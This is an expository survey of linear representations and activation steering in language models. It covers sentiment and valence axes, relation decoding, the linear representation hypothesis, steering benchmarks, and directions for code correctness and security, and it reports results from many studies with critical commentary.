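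### A valence axis from nine emotions

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) looked for a similar direction in newer models without using sentiment labels. He wrote roughly 50 short paragraphs for each of nine categories, including anger, joy and neutral, and averaged the model's activations at the last token within each category. The first principal component of the nine averages is the "valence axis", which runs from unpleasant to pleasant.

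In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a positive treebank sentence scored higher on this axis than a negative one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. An axis built from nine single words instead of paragraphs did no better than chance. Radwan then removed the original axis from every token at every layer and compared the effect with that of removing three random directions.

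| Model | Accuracy before | After removing the axis | Average change with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | −0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | −0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | −0.08 points |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look because they measure the accuracy of a linear classifier that reads the model's activations, not of the model's own answers. Radwan trained this classifier on the unaltered model. If the classifier relied on the valence axis, removing that axis would lower its accuracy even if the model itself did not use the axis.

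Random directions are also an easy comparison because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they have almost no overlap with whatever the classifier uses. A harder test would be to remove the direction of an unrelated concept that has an equally large effect on the activations. The steering results are another reason for doubt. Adding the axis to the activations steered Llama and Mistral models but had no clear effect on Gemma or Qwen, even though Qwen3-8B showed the largest drop.

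The method is also limited to concepts that vary by degree. On a benchmark of 500 categorical concepts, it did no better than random directions. Radwan built similar axes for networks that process images, sounds and brain recordings, and found that a classifier trained on the text scores also worked on scores from the other three. But this classifier has only a slope and a threshold, and his measure depends only on the order of the scores, so the result shows that each axis works in its own network without showing that the networks share a direction.

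### From Poland to Warsaw by addition

A sentiment direction describes one property of a text, while the word-vector offsets of 2013 described relations between words. Researchers did the arithmetic with those offsets outside the network. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that a transformer sometimes does similar arithmetic internally.

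Researchers gave GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by the same question about Poland. After each layer, they applied the model's final output step to the residual stream to see which word it would predict at that point. From layer 15 the top word was "Poland", and at layer 19 it changed to "Warsaw". The change came from the output of that layer's feed-forward block, which the model adds to the stream.

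If this output is a general step from country to capital, it should also work for other countries. Merullo and colleagues tested this on a meaningless repeating text ("table mug free China table mug free ..."), where the model would next predict "China". When they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward blocks from layer 18 onwards with the stored vector from the Poland question, the model predicted "Beijing" instead.

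*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, by Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), describes an arrangement of vectors in which this works. The first number below says how strongly a word belongs to the task of naming capitals, and the second distinguishes one country from another:

Poland = (0.1, 1), Warsaw = (1, 1), China = (0.1, −1), Beijing = (1, −1).

The vector (1, 0) contains no information about Poland or China. Adding it to Poland gives (1.1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with Warsaw and 0.74 with Poland. Adding it to China gives (1.1, −1), which is closest to Beijing.

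Across all countries tested, the right capital became the top prediction only 21 per cent of the time, although on average its rank rose from about tenth to third. The most common failure was that nothing changed, which happened for 37 per cent of countries. A vector for capitalising words succeeded 54 per cent of the time, and one for the past tense succeeded 8 per cent of the time. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, capitalising worked well but the other two effects were weaker.

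The mechanism also seems to apply only when the model has to recall the answer. If the prompt already contained "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", the model predicted "Warsaw" without first predicting "Poland". Merullo and colleagues compared the two situations in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, by asking for the colour of an object in a list. In one version the model could copy the colour from the prompt, and in the other it had to capitalise the word. Removing 24 feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by 17 points in the first version and 73 in the second.

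The researchers did not find the pattern for a person's nationality, a country's official language or the kind of animal something is. In these relations, several subjects can have the same answer, and word-vector offsets had also done poorly on such relations. Shared answers don't fully explain why the pattern was missing, though, because noun plurals mostly failed to show it even though each noun has its own plural.

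### Relations that a linear map can decode

Adding the same offset to two different vectors cannot give the same result. Suppose Argentina is (1, 2), Mexico is (1, −1) and Spanish is (3, 0). Getting to Spanish requires adding (2, −2) to Argentina but (2, 1) to Mexico. A linear map can discard the second number, which leaves (1, 0) for both countries. Adding (2, 0) then gives (3, 0) for both.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps. For a subject such as Miles Davis, let s be the activation at the last token of the name in a middle layer, and o the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". For each relation, they approximate everything the model does in between by

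o ≈ β W s + b.

The table W comes from the model itself. It records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. The vector b makes up the remaining difference, and β is a constant above 1 that compensates for W underestimating the changes.

They tested the map on new subjects from 47 relations in GPT-J. In almost half of the relations, it predicted the same first token as the full model for more than 60 per cent of subjects. An offset alone did clearly worse. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method matched the model more than 6 per cent of the time, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies.

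The map can also be used in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, one takes the final activation o′ for a guitarist and changes s by

Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o).

In practice, the researchers used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of W. Across relations, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.84 with how well the map predicted the model's answers. The edits succeeded more often than the predictions for almost all relations, so a rough linear approximation can be good enough for control.

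A relation's map can recover a fact that the model does not output. When a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asked for the capital, GPT-J nearly always repeated "Oslo". Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was correct 2 per cent of the time, while applying the map to the last mention of the subject gave the correct answer 54 per cent of the time.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked why linear maps work much better for some relations than for others. In OLMo-3-7B, a linear map matched the model's output for 87.5 per cent of countries and their capitals but only 7.5 per cent of people and their fathers. They measured what the model tends to associate with a subject using the prompt "... is known for", which names no relation. Across 28 relations, the linear map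 tended to work better when the answer was more prominent among these associations, with a correlation of 0.74.

Whether a relation is linear seems to depend largely on what the model has already encoded about the subject. Rohweder and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear maps worked better for subjects and objects that often occur together in the training text. Word vectors had also worked better for frequent pairs.

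Some high scores are less impressive than they seem. The gender of a first name has only two likely answers. For universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could often match that token without indicating the right university.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All this work is based on the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some of them this way. The weak version is hard to refute, because finding that one concept isn't represented as a direction doesn't rule out that others are.

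Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give an exact statement for the last step of a language model. The model turns the text x into a vector λ(x), has a vector γ(y) for every possible next word y, and predicts

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Take pairs of words that differ only in one concept, such as king and queen or man and woman. The concept has a linear representation if there is a vector γ_W such that, for every pair,

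γ(queen) − γ(king) = α γ_W,

where α is positive but may differ between pairs. This is the offset idea from word vectors, except that the offsets only have to be parallel.

The reading version of the hypothesis follows directly. Dividing the two probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x) · γ_W,

so a linear probe with the weights γ_W can read from λ(x) which word the model favours.

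For the steering version, we need a vector λ_W that we can add to λ(x). Adding c λ_W changes the logarithm above by c α λ_W · γ_W. It should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the next word is English or French. If γ_Z is the reading direction for such a concept, the conditions are

λ_W · γ_W > 0 and λ_W · γ_Z = 0.

The reading and steering vectors are therefore generally different. If gender and language were the only concepts, one could get λ_W from γ_W with the correction that Shen and colleagues used to edit a face's age without adding glasses.

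Park and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, multiplying γ_W by the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the word vectors gives λ_W. This avoids having to list every other concept and make λ_W perpendicular to all of them, which would be impractical. The main assumption is that independent concepts are uncorrelated over words drawn at random from the vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-7B, they found directions for gender, translation, word forms and capitals, among others, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

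They also expected independent concepts to be perpendicular after this transformation, and found that they mostly were. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so this part of the evidence is weak. The derivations of the reading and steering versions do not depend on this evidence.

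The exact statement covers only the last layer, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment directions generalised best in the middle layers. It also needs pairs of single words, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and tests it on over 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

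Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also warn against treating probes and steering vectors as the same kind of object in other layers. In a simple attention layer, doubling the first coordinate of every key and halving that of every query leaves the output unchanged, because only their products matter. To preserve their effects, one must also double the first coordinate of any vector added to the keys and halve that of any probe that reads them. This changes the cosine between the vector and the probe although the model computes the same thing, so the cosine cannot measure anything about the model itself.

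### Circles, spirals and the choice of concept

The strong version of the hypothesis is false if "direction" means a single line, and the survey by Lee and colleagues lists several counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, and three other models arrange numbers in a spiral when adding them. A type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers, where a vector's length matters as well as its direction.

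Days of the week do not fit on a line. If moving to the next day always meant adding the same vector, seven steps would add up to zero, because they lead back to the start, so the vector itself would be zero. On a circle, each step is a rotation, and the offset changes from day to day. With Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), so the offset is (−0.38, 0.78) from Monday to Tuesday and (−0.85, 0.19) from Tuesday to Wednesday.

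The circle still lies in a flat two-dimensional space, and a rotation is a linear map. Yao and colleagues therefore regard the circle as compatible with a form of the hypothesis that allows a concept to occupy several dimensions. The difference matters for controlling the model, because adding a fixed vector will not move each day forward to the next.

In other cases, a representation looks nonlinear only because researchers probed for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99 per cent accurate at identifying whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. The two descriptions are equivalent if one knows whose turn it is, but converting between them requires reversing the colours after every move,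 which a linear probe cannot do.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with its number of units, even if each feature must have a direction and be readable by a linear probe.

### Why training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces linear structure to the way language models learn to predict the next word. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the paper attributes this structure to the prediction task combined with gradient descent's tendency to settle on particular solutions when many would fit the data equally well.

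The first part resembles the explanation for word vectors. Changing "He is the" to "She is the" changes λ(x) by some vector δ, which changes the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" by δ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the odds of "woman" against "man" change by the same factor in real text, a model that predicts well must give both offsets the same dot product with δ. The offsets could still differ in any direction perpendicular to δ, so the tendency of gradient descent would have to make them parallel.

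As Lee and colleagues note, this theory too applies only to the layer just before the prediction. The weights provide some evidence about earlier layers. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if layers pass information through directions, a feed-forward unit's input weights should resemble a sum of vectors that earlier parts of the model write to the stream. In GPT-2 small, unweighted sums had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the weights of over 80 per cent of units in the first layer. In the middle layers, the similarity reached 0.3 for 30 to 50 per cent of units, so the idea explains the first layer fairly well but leaves much of the middle layers unexplained.

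Bu and colleagues analyse how a model could learn the step from a country to its capital. They prove that a small transformer trained by gradient descent on questions and answers learns the vector for the task and can add it to new subjects. If it is trained on bare pairs of words and labels instead, it memorises details of the individual words. Their proof assumes data in which every concept already has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, so it explains how a model comes to add such vectors but not why the directions exist. They limit their claim to facts with one-token answers.

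## Adding a direction to steer a large language model, 2022 to 2026

Tigges and colleagues changed a model's sentiment direction to find out whether the model used it. The same operation might also be a practical tool, because adding a vector to the residual stream takes almost no computation and could let a user adjust the tone, topic or quality of the output without retraining the model. PPLM had changed a transformer's activations in 2019, but it calculated a new change for every token. Later researchers tried to find one vector in advance and reuse it.

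### A vector for every sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether a single vector could make the smallest GPT-2 write a chosen sentence. They started with a random vector z, added it to the model's hidden state, and used gradient descent on z to maximise

Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, z),

where x_1, x_2, ... are the tokens of the sentence. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed.

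How well the model reproduced the sentences depended on where they added z. When they added it in layer 6 of 12, the model reproduced them exactly, and it did almost as well when they added z only at the first token (a BLEU score of 99.8 out of 100). The score was 34 when they added z at the input layer and 7 when they added it just before the output step.

Such a vector is more like an image generator's latent code than a concept direction, because it specifies one whole output. But the researchers also subtracted the average vector of 100 negative restaurant reviews from the average vector of 100 positive ones, and added λ times the difference to the vector of a new sentence. With λ = 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty".

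The method changed sentiment about as well as some models that other groups had trained for the task, but clearly worse than other such models. At high values of λ, the model often repeated words. Every sentence also needed its own run of gradient descent, so the method was inconvenient for controlling new text.

### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, avoided the search by taking the vector from the model's own activations. Their method, activation addition, has four steps:

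1. Choose two prompts that differ in the wanted property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream where it enters layer l.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add c times the difference at layer l, and let the later layers continue as usual.

In symbols, the change is

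h_l ← h_l + c (h_l⁺ − h_l⁻).

The user has to choose the prompts, the layer, the token positions at which to add the vector, and the strength c. With the vector for love added, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Adding a vector for weddings to GPT-2 XL raised the share of texts containing a wedding-related word from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent. The vector worked best when added around layer 6. For other topics, vectors made from single words made all but one more frequent, but only by 5 to 20 per cent.

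Turner and colleagues also tried to reduce toxicity in OPT, an older model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters. Steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but the text became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 8.9 to 13.8. In LLaMA-3-8B, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with little loss of fluency. Using a written prompt instead of steering raised OPT's toxicity score to 0.200, but this is weak evidence against prompting because OPT had not been trained to follow instructions.

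There is also a theoretical argument for steering. A model trained on the work of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may be able to write eloquently and to write mathematics. But if its training text never combined the two, it may give eloquent mathematics a low probability after any prompt. Turner and colleagues suggest that changing the activations might make the model use both abilities at once.

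A single pair of prompts isolates a concept poorly, because the two prompts also differ in other ways. Contrastive activation addition, a later variant described in *ChainSearch* (2026), therefore uses the difference between averages over many examples.

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) uses the average over a sample of ordinary training text in place of the average over examples without the property, so the method needs only examples that have the property. Averaging reduces accidental differences between individual examples, but it does not remove consistent differences between the two sets of texts, such as length if the texts with the property are usually longer.

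### The Golden Gate Bridge and personality traits

The best-known demonstration of steering came from Anthropic in May 2024. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's chat models, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They clamped this feature at ten times its highest normal value. The model then mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects and described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form.

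Clamping a feature is closely related to adding a vector. If a feature has value f and direction d, clamping it at k adds (k − f) d to the activation. The change is therefore smaller where the feature is already active, whereas activation addition always makes the same change.

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, apply the difference of averages to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can extract such a vector from a written description of the trait alone. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait, which may be useful if further training has introduced it by accident. Developers can also monitor a trait through its vector without changing the model. Researchers later made ten vectors, one for each end of the five "Big Five" personality dimensions, and found they could combine traits by adding and subtracting the vectors.

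### Steering against written requests

The bridge demonstration showed strong control over a topic, but a steered model also needs to answer the user's question. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored steering methods on both and compared them with prompting and finetuning (further training of the model's weights). The tests used two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models and sets of 500 concepts. Each concept had 72 example answers that contained it and 72 that did not.

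Another language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the request (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, while a fluent text about the bridge that ignores the request scores 0. The researchers chose the strength on half of the requests for each concept and tested it on the other half.

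Prompting did best, followed by finetuning. Of the methods that change activations, only one came close. It learns a single vector w to both detect the concept and steer towards it. During training, it adds m w to every token's activation h, where m is the average of the k largest values of ReLU(h · w) in the text. The difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting concepts but did much worse at steering.

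Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of averages at both tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this was partly because of how researchers had chosen and labelled the features. When they used labelled examples to choose and label the features, the features steered almost as well as LoRA, a common finetuning method that trains a small number of added weights. That would still make them less effective than prompting.

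In the broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models. Besides relevance and fluency, they measured knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, social bias and safety. In their main prompting method, a language model turns the concept into a short instruction that goes before the user's request.

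The table shows changes in the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters, measured on scales from 0 to 2. "Other languages" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
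| LoRA finetuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Learned vector with a strength that varies by token (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The difference of averages, the method closest to activation addition, had about a third of the effect of prompting and did more damage. A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but its answers were less relevant. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven kinds of side effect into one measure. In both models, no method that changes activations expressed the concept better than prompting without larger side effects on this measure.

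The measure gives all eleven equal weight, so someone who cares mostly about the concept might still choose A-PSR. One can also adjust the strength of steering continuously, which prompting doesn't allow, but stronger steering generally brought more side effects. Gemma-2 dates from 2024, so the results may not carry over to current models. Prompting may be an even stronger competitor on newer models, since they are better at following instructions.

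### Concepts that respond and concepts that do not

The results behind these averages vary widely between concepts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits, but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge. Across all its tests, steered texts scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted texts, and 44.0 for relevance, against about 80.

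A concept can also be present in a layer where steering has no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports this for factual concepts in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The nonlinear readability score there was above 0.7, but the linear score was zero because the layer did not represent the concepts in a form aligned with the model's output. Across five models, a concept's highest linear score in any layer predicted how well it could be steered, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. For continents, the highest score was 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the highest score was below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

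The success of steering also depends on the examples used to make the vector. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), earlier work by Tan and colleagues suggested that the dataset often explains success better than the choice of model. The 2026 paper finds that steering tends to work better when the activations of the positive and negative examples are further apart, so one could check this distance before using a set of examples.

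The side effects of steering are hard to predict from the directions alone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three open models towards each of 67 behaviours and measured the effect on all the others. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards behaviour A could strengthen behaviour B, while steering towards B weakened A. The cosine between two directions is the same in both orders, so it cannot explain this asymmetry. Similarity between directions accounted for at most 23 per cent of the side effects.

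In face generators, by contrast, the cosine between two attributes' directions roughly matched the correlation between the attributes' scores. A language model's later layers seem to make this relationship much less simple.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, weak steering sometimes had the side effect of improving unrelated abilities. Reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement, which would not happen if any disturbance had the same effect. The vectors seem to contain other concepts too, some of which happen to help.

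### Predicting whether a program is correct

Code is a useful test for steering because one can check the result by running it. A model that writes a wrong program might have some internal sign that the program is wrong, which steering could perhaps use.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for an internal sign of correct code in four models. They compared the activations for correct and incorrect programs for the same task, found the main direction of variation among the differences, and used it to score new programs. Having the model write several programs and keeping the best-scoring one raised the success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, by 21.3 per cent on average. The gain from a ranking program trained for this purpose was 17.7 per cent.

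On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external libraries, the improvement over the baseline was 51.1 per cent. Choosing one of the programs at random improved on the same baseline by 32.5 per cent, so the direction added only about 14 per cent over random choice (1.511 divided by 1.325).

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, then tried 576 combinations of models, tasks and ways to compute the direction. They used the direction to pick the correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. On BigCodeBench, the original procedure averaged 41 per cent over the four models. Accuracy rose to 74 per cent when they used the difference of averages and averaged the activations over the whole program instead of reading only the last token.

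However, this success depended on fitting the direction to other BigCodeBench tasks. With the same settings but a direction fitted to artificial tasks, accuracy was between 16 and 28 per cent. On HumanEval, the best settings were different and varied by model.

One possible reason is that the correct programs came with the benchmark, while language models had written the incorrect ones. The two kinds may differ in style, and a difference of averages includes every systematic difference between them. To remove such differences, the researchers made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing "==" with "!=", and kept the versions that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind very accurately but did not help rank the usual candidates.

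Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, also found the signal in diffusion language models, which start with a masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing one token after another. A direction ranked a passing program above a failing one for the same problem 68 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

The direction also had some success with small changes such as "<" to "<=", so it does not rely on style alone. But the model's own confidence did about as well. In one diffusion model, the direction scored 0.842 and confidence 0.838, where 0.5 is chance. That comparison used only 19 problems, so it could easily miss a real advantage for either. In an ordinary code model, confidence scored slightly higher, 0.703 to 0.677.

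Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for single features in Gemma-2-2B and report one that detects incorrect programs with an F1 score of 0.821. Their percentages imply that about 70 per cent of the programs were incorrect, so labelling every program as incorrect would also give an F1 score of 0.82. On the scale where 0.5 is chance, the feature scored only about 0.6.

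### Trying to make programs correct

Adding these directions has not made code more reliable. In their first steering experiment, Miglani and colleagues found that a diffusion model's programs passed the tests 43.3 per cent of the time without steering and 42.9 per cent with random vectors of the same length. Steering towards the "passing" direction lowered the pass rate to 38.8 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 29.8 per cent. In a second experiment, the model solved 15 of 30 tasks without steering, 14 when steered towards passing and 5 when steered towards failing.

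They also used gradient descent to find a vector that made the tokens of the reference solutions more likely. With this vector, the model solved only 5 of the 30 tasks, and 9 of its programs compiled, compared with 26 before. The poor results therefore probably have some cause besides the use of a direction made for prediction.

Tahimic and Cheng added the direction of one feature, which fixed 4.04 per cent of the programs that had been wrong (about 11 programs) but broke 14.66 per cent of those that had been right (about 17).

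They suggest steering only when their detector predicts an error. But at the threshold they report, the detector flags almost every program, including nearly all the correct ones, so this would prevent little of the damage. A stricter threshold would miss more errors, and with a score of 0.6, the trade-off would probably be poor.

When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to this feature's direction, 83.6 per cent of the correct programs broke, compared with 19.0 per cent for a control feature. The model often produced only comments or empty text. It evidently depends on the direction to write code at all, and this dependence may have little to do with whether the code is correct.

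### Security as a narrower target

Steering has had more success with security. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, showed models a secure and an insecure version of the same Python code and recorded the activations for choosing each one. They averaged the differences over 50 such pairs to get a direction. Directions made the same way from C++ and Java examples were similar to the Python one, with cosines of 0.58 to 0.95.

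The researchers then added or subtracted the Python direction while six models completed 91 pieces of code in Python and C or C++. Unit tests checked whether the programs worked, and two analysis tools looked for vulnerabilities. The last three columns show the share of programs that passed both checks.

| Model | Working programs, unsteered | Working programs, direction added | Working and secure, direction subtracted | Working and secure, unsteered | Working and secure, direction added |
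|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.9% | 53.1% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 75.9% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral | 73.2% | 76.5% | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 80.3% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| Code Llama | 68.1% | 65.7% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 73.0% | 72.9% | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Adding the direction improved every model by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. Subtracting it should have made the code less secure, but the combined score rose slightly in Llama 3.1 and Code Llama. A comparison with random vectors would help show how much of the gain is specific to security.

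On Llama 3.1, forcing or forbidding hand-picked keywords gave 59.2 per cent, better than steering alone, and combining the two methods gave 61.6 per cent. Adding a comment that asked for secure code gave 46.2 per cent, less than the model achieved without any intervention. These models were completing existing code, where prompting would not be expected to work best.

Security may be easier to steer than correctness because many vulnerabilities have a standard fix, whereas a wrong algorithm has no standard replacement that suits every task. In one of Wendlinger and colleagues' examples, the unsafe program pastes a user's input directly into a database command, while the safe one passes it separately. The model can already write both, so steering only has to make the safe version more likely. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) computes directions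 in much the same way for a similar choice, between programming languages or libraries.

### The several properties called quality

Miglani and colleagues suggest that a single verdict of right or wrong is too coarse to repair a program. One program may need a different loop condition, another a missing update, and a third a new algorithm. To see how a direction could predict correctness perfectly and still be useless for steering, suppose that a model has two units and that only the first affects the next line of code:

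| Program | Activation |
|---|---|
| Loop stops one step too early | (−1, 0) |
| Loop runs one step too long | (1, 0) |
| Correct | (0, 0.3) |

If the two errors are equally common, the average for wrong programs is (0, 0). The difference of averages is (0, 0.3), and a probe along this direction separates right from wrong programs perfectly. Adding the difference to the first program's vector gives (−1, 0.3). The probe classifies the result as correct, but the loop still stops too early. To fix the program, we would have to add 1 to the first unit, but the same change would make the second program worse.

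A direction for image quality seemed to work in face generators, where any undistorted face is acceptable, but a program has to meet a particular specification.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, treats correctness, readability and maintainability, speed, and security as separate dimensions of code quality. They don't always improve together. Across thirteen current models, more capable ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any dimension besides the one they were trying to improve.

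The directions that Wendlinger and colleagues found also suggest that security and correctness are distinct properties. The cosine between the two directions was 0.02 in Llama 3.1, 0.09 in Llama 2, and between 0.19 and 0.44 in three models specialised in code. This evidence is limited, since the cosine is a poor guide to side effects. But in some models, a single vector for "good code" would have to combine directions that have little in common.

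Even readability has several parts. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, look for separate directions for comments, naming and simple control flow, so that a beginner could ask for more comments and an expert for shorter code. They worry that the three would interfere with one another, and therefore require them to be perpendicular. If S_k is the table of variances and covariances for property k, they choose unit vectors d_1, d_2 and d_3 that maximise

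Σ_k d_kᵀ S_k d_k.

This may not prevent interference, because perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers. The calculation of S_k is also questionable, because it could miss the change that all the examples share. Gao and colleagues take the differences between the activations for readable and unreadable code, then subtract the average difference from each one. Suppose the differences are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). Subtracting their average, (2, 0), which is the part they share, leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), whose main direction is (0, 1).

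Their main test is also indirect. They ask a model whether a piece of code has, for example, good naming, and measure how steering changes the probability of the right answer. In a pilot experiment, models that became better at such judgements also assigned a higher relative probability to readable code. This is encouraging, but the main test does not measure the readability of programs the steered model writes.

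Written requests also work poorly for such a broad target. When Kadam asked models for better code in a single attempt, analysis tools found more problems than before, while complexity and automatic judges' scores hardly changed. Generating several programs and choosing one with the help of an analysis tool worked better. Of 66 prominent techniques for improving code, only one clearly beat this approach on its main target, about what we would expect by chance. For now, a correctness direction therefore seems more promising for choosing among finished programs than for steering the model as it writes them.
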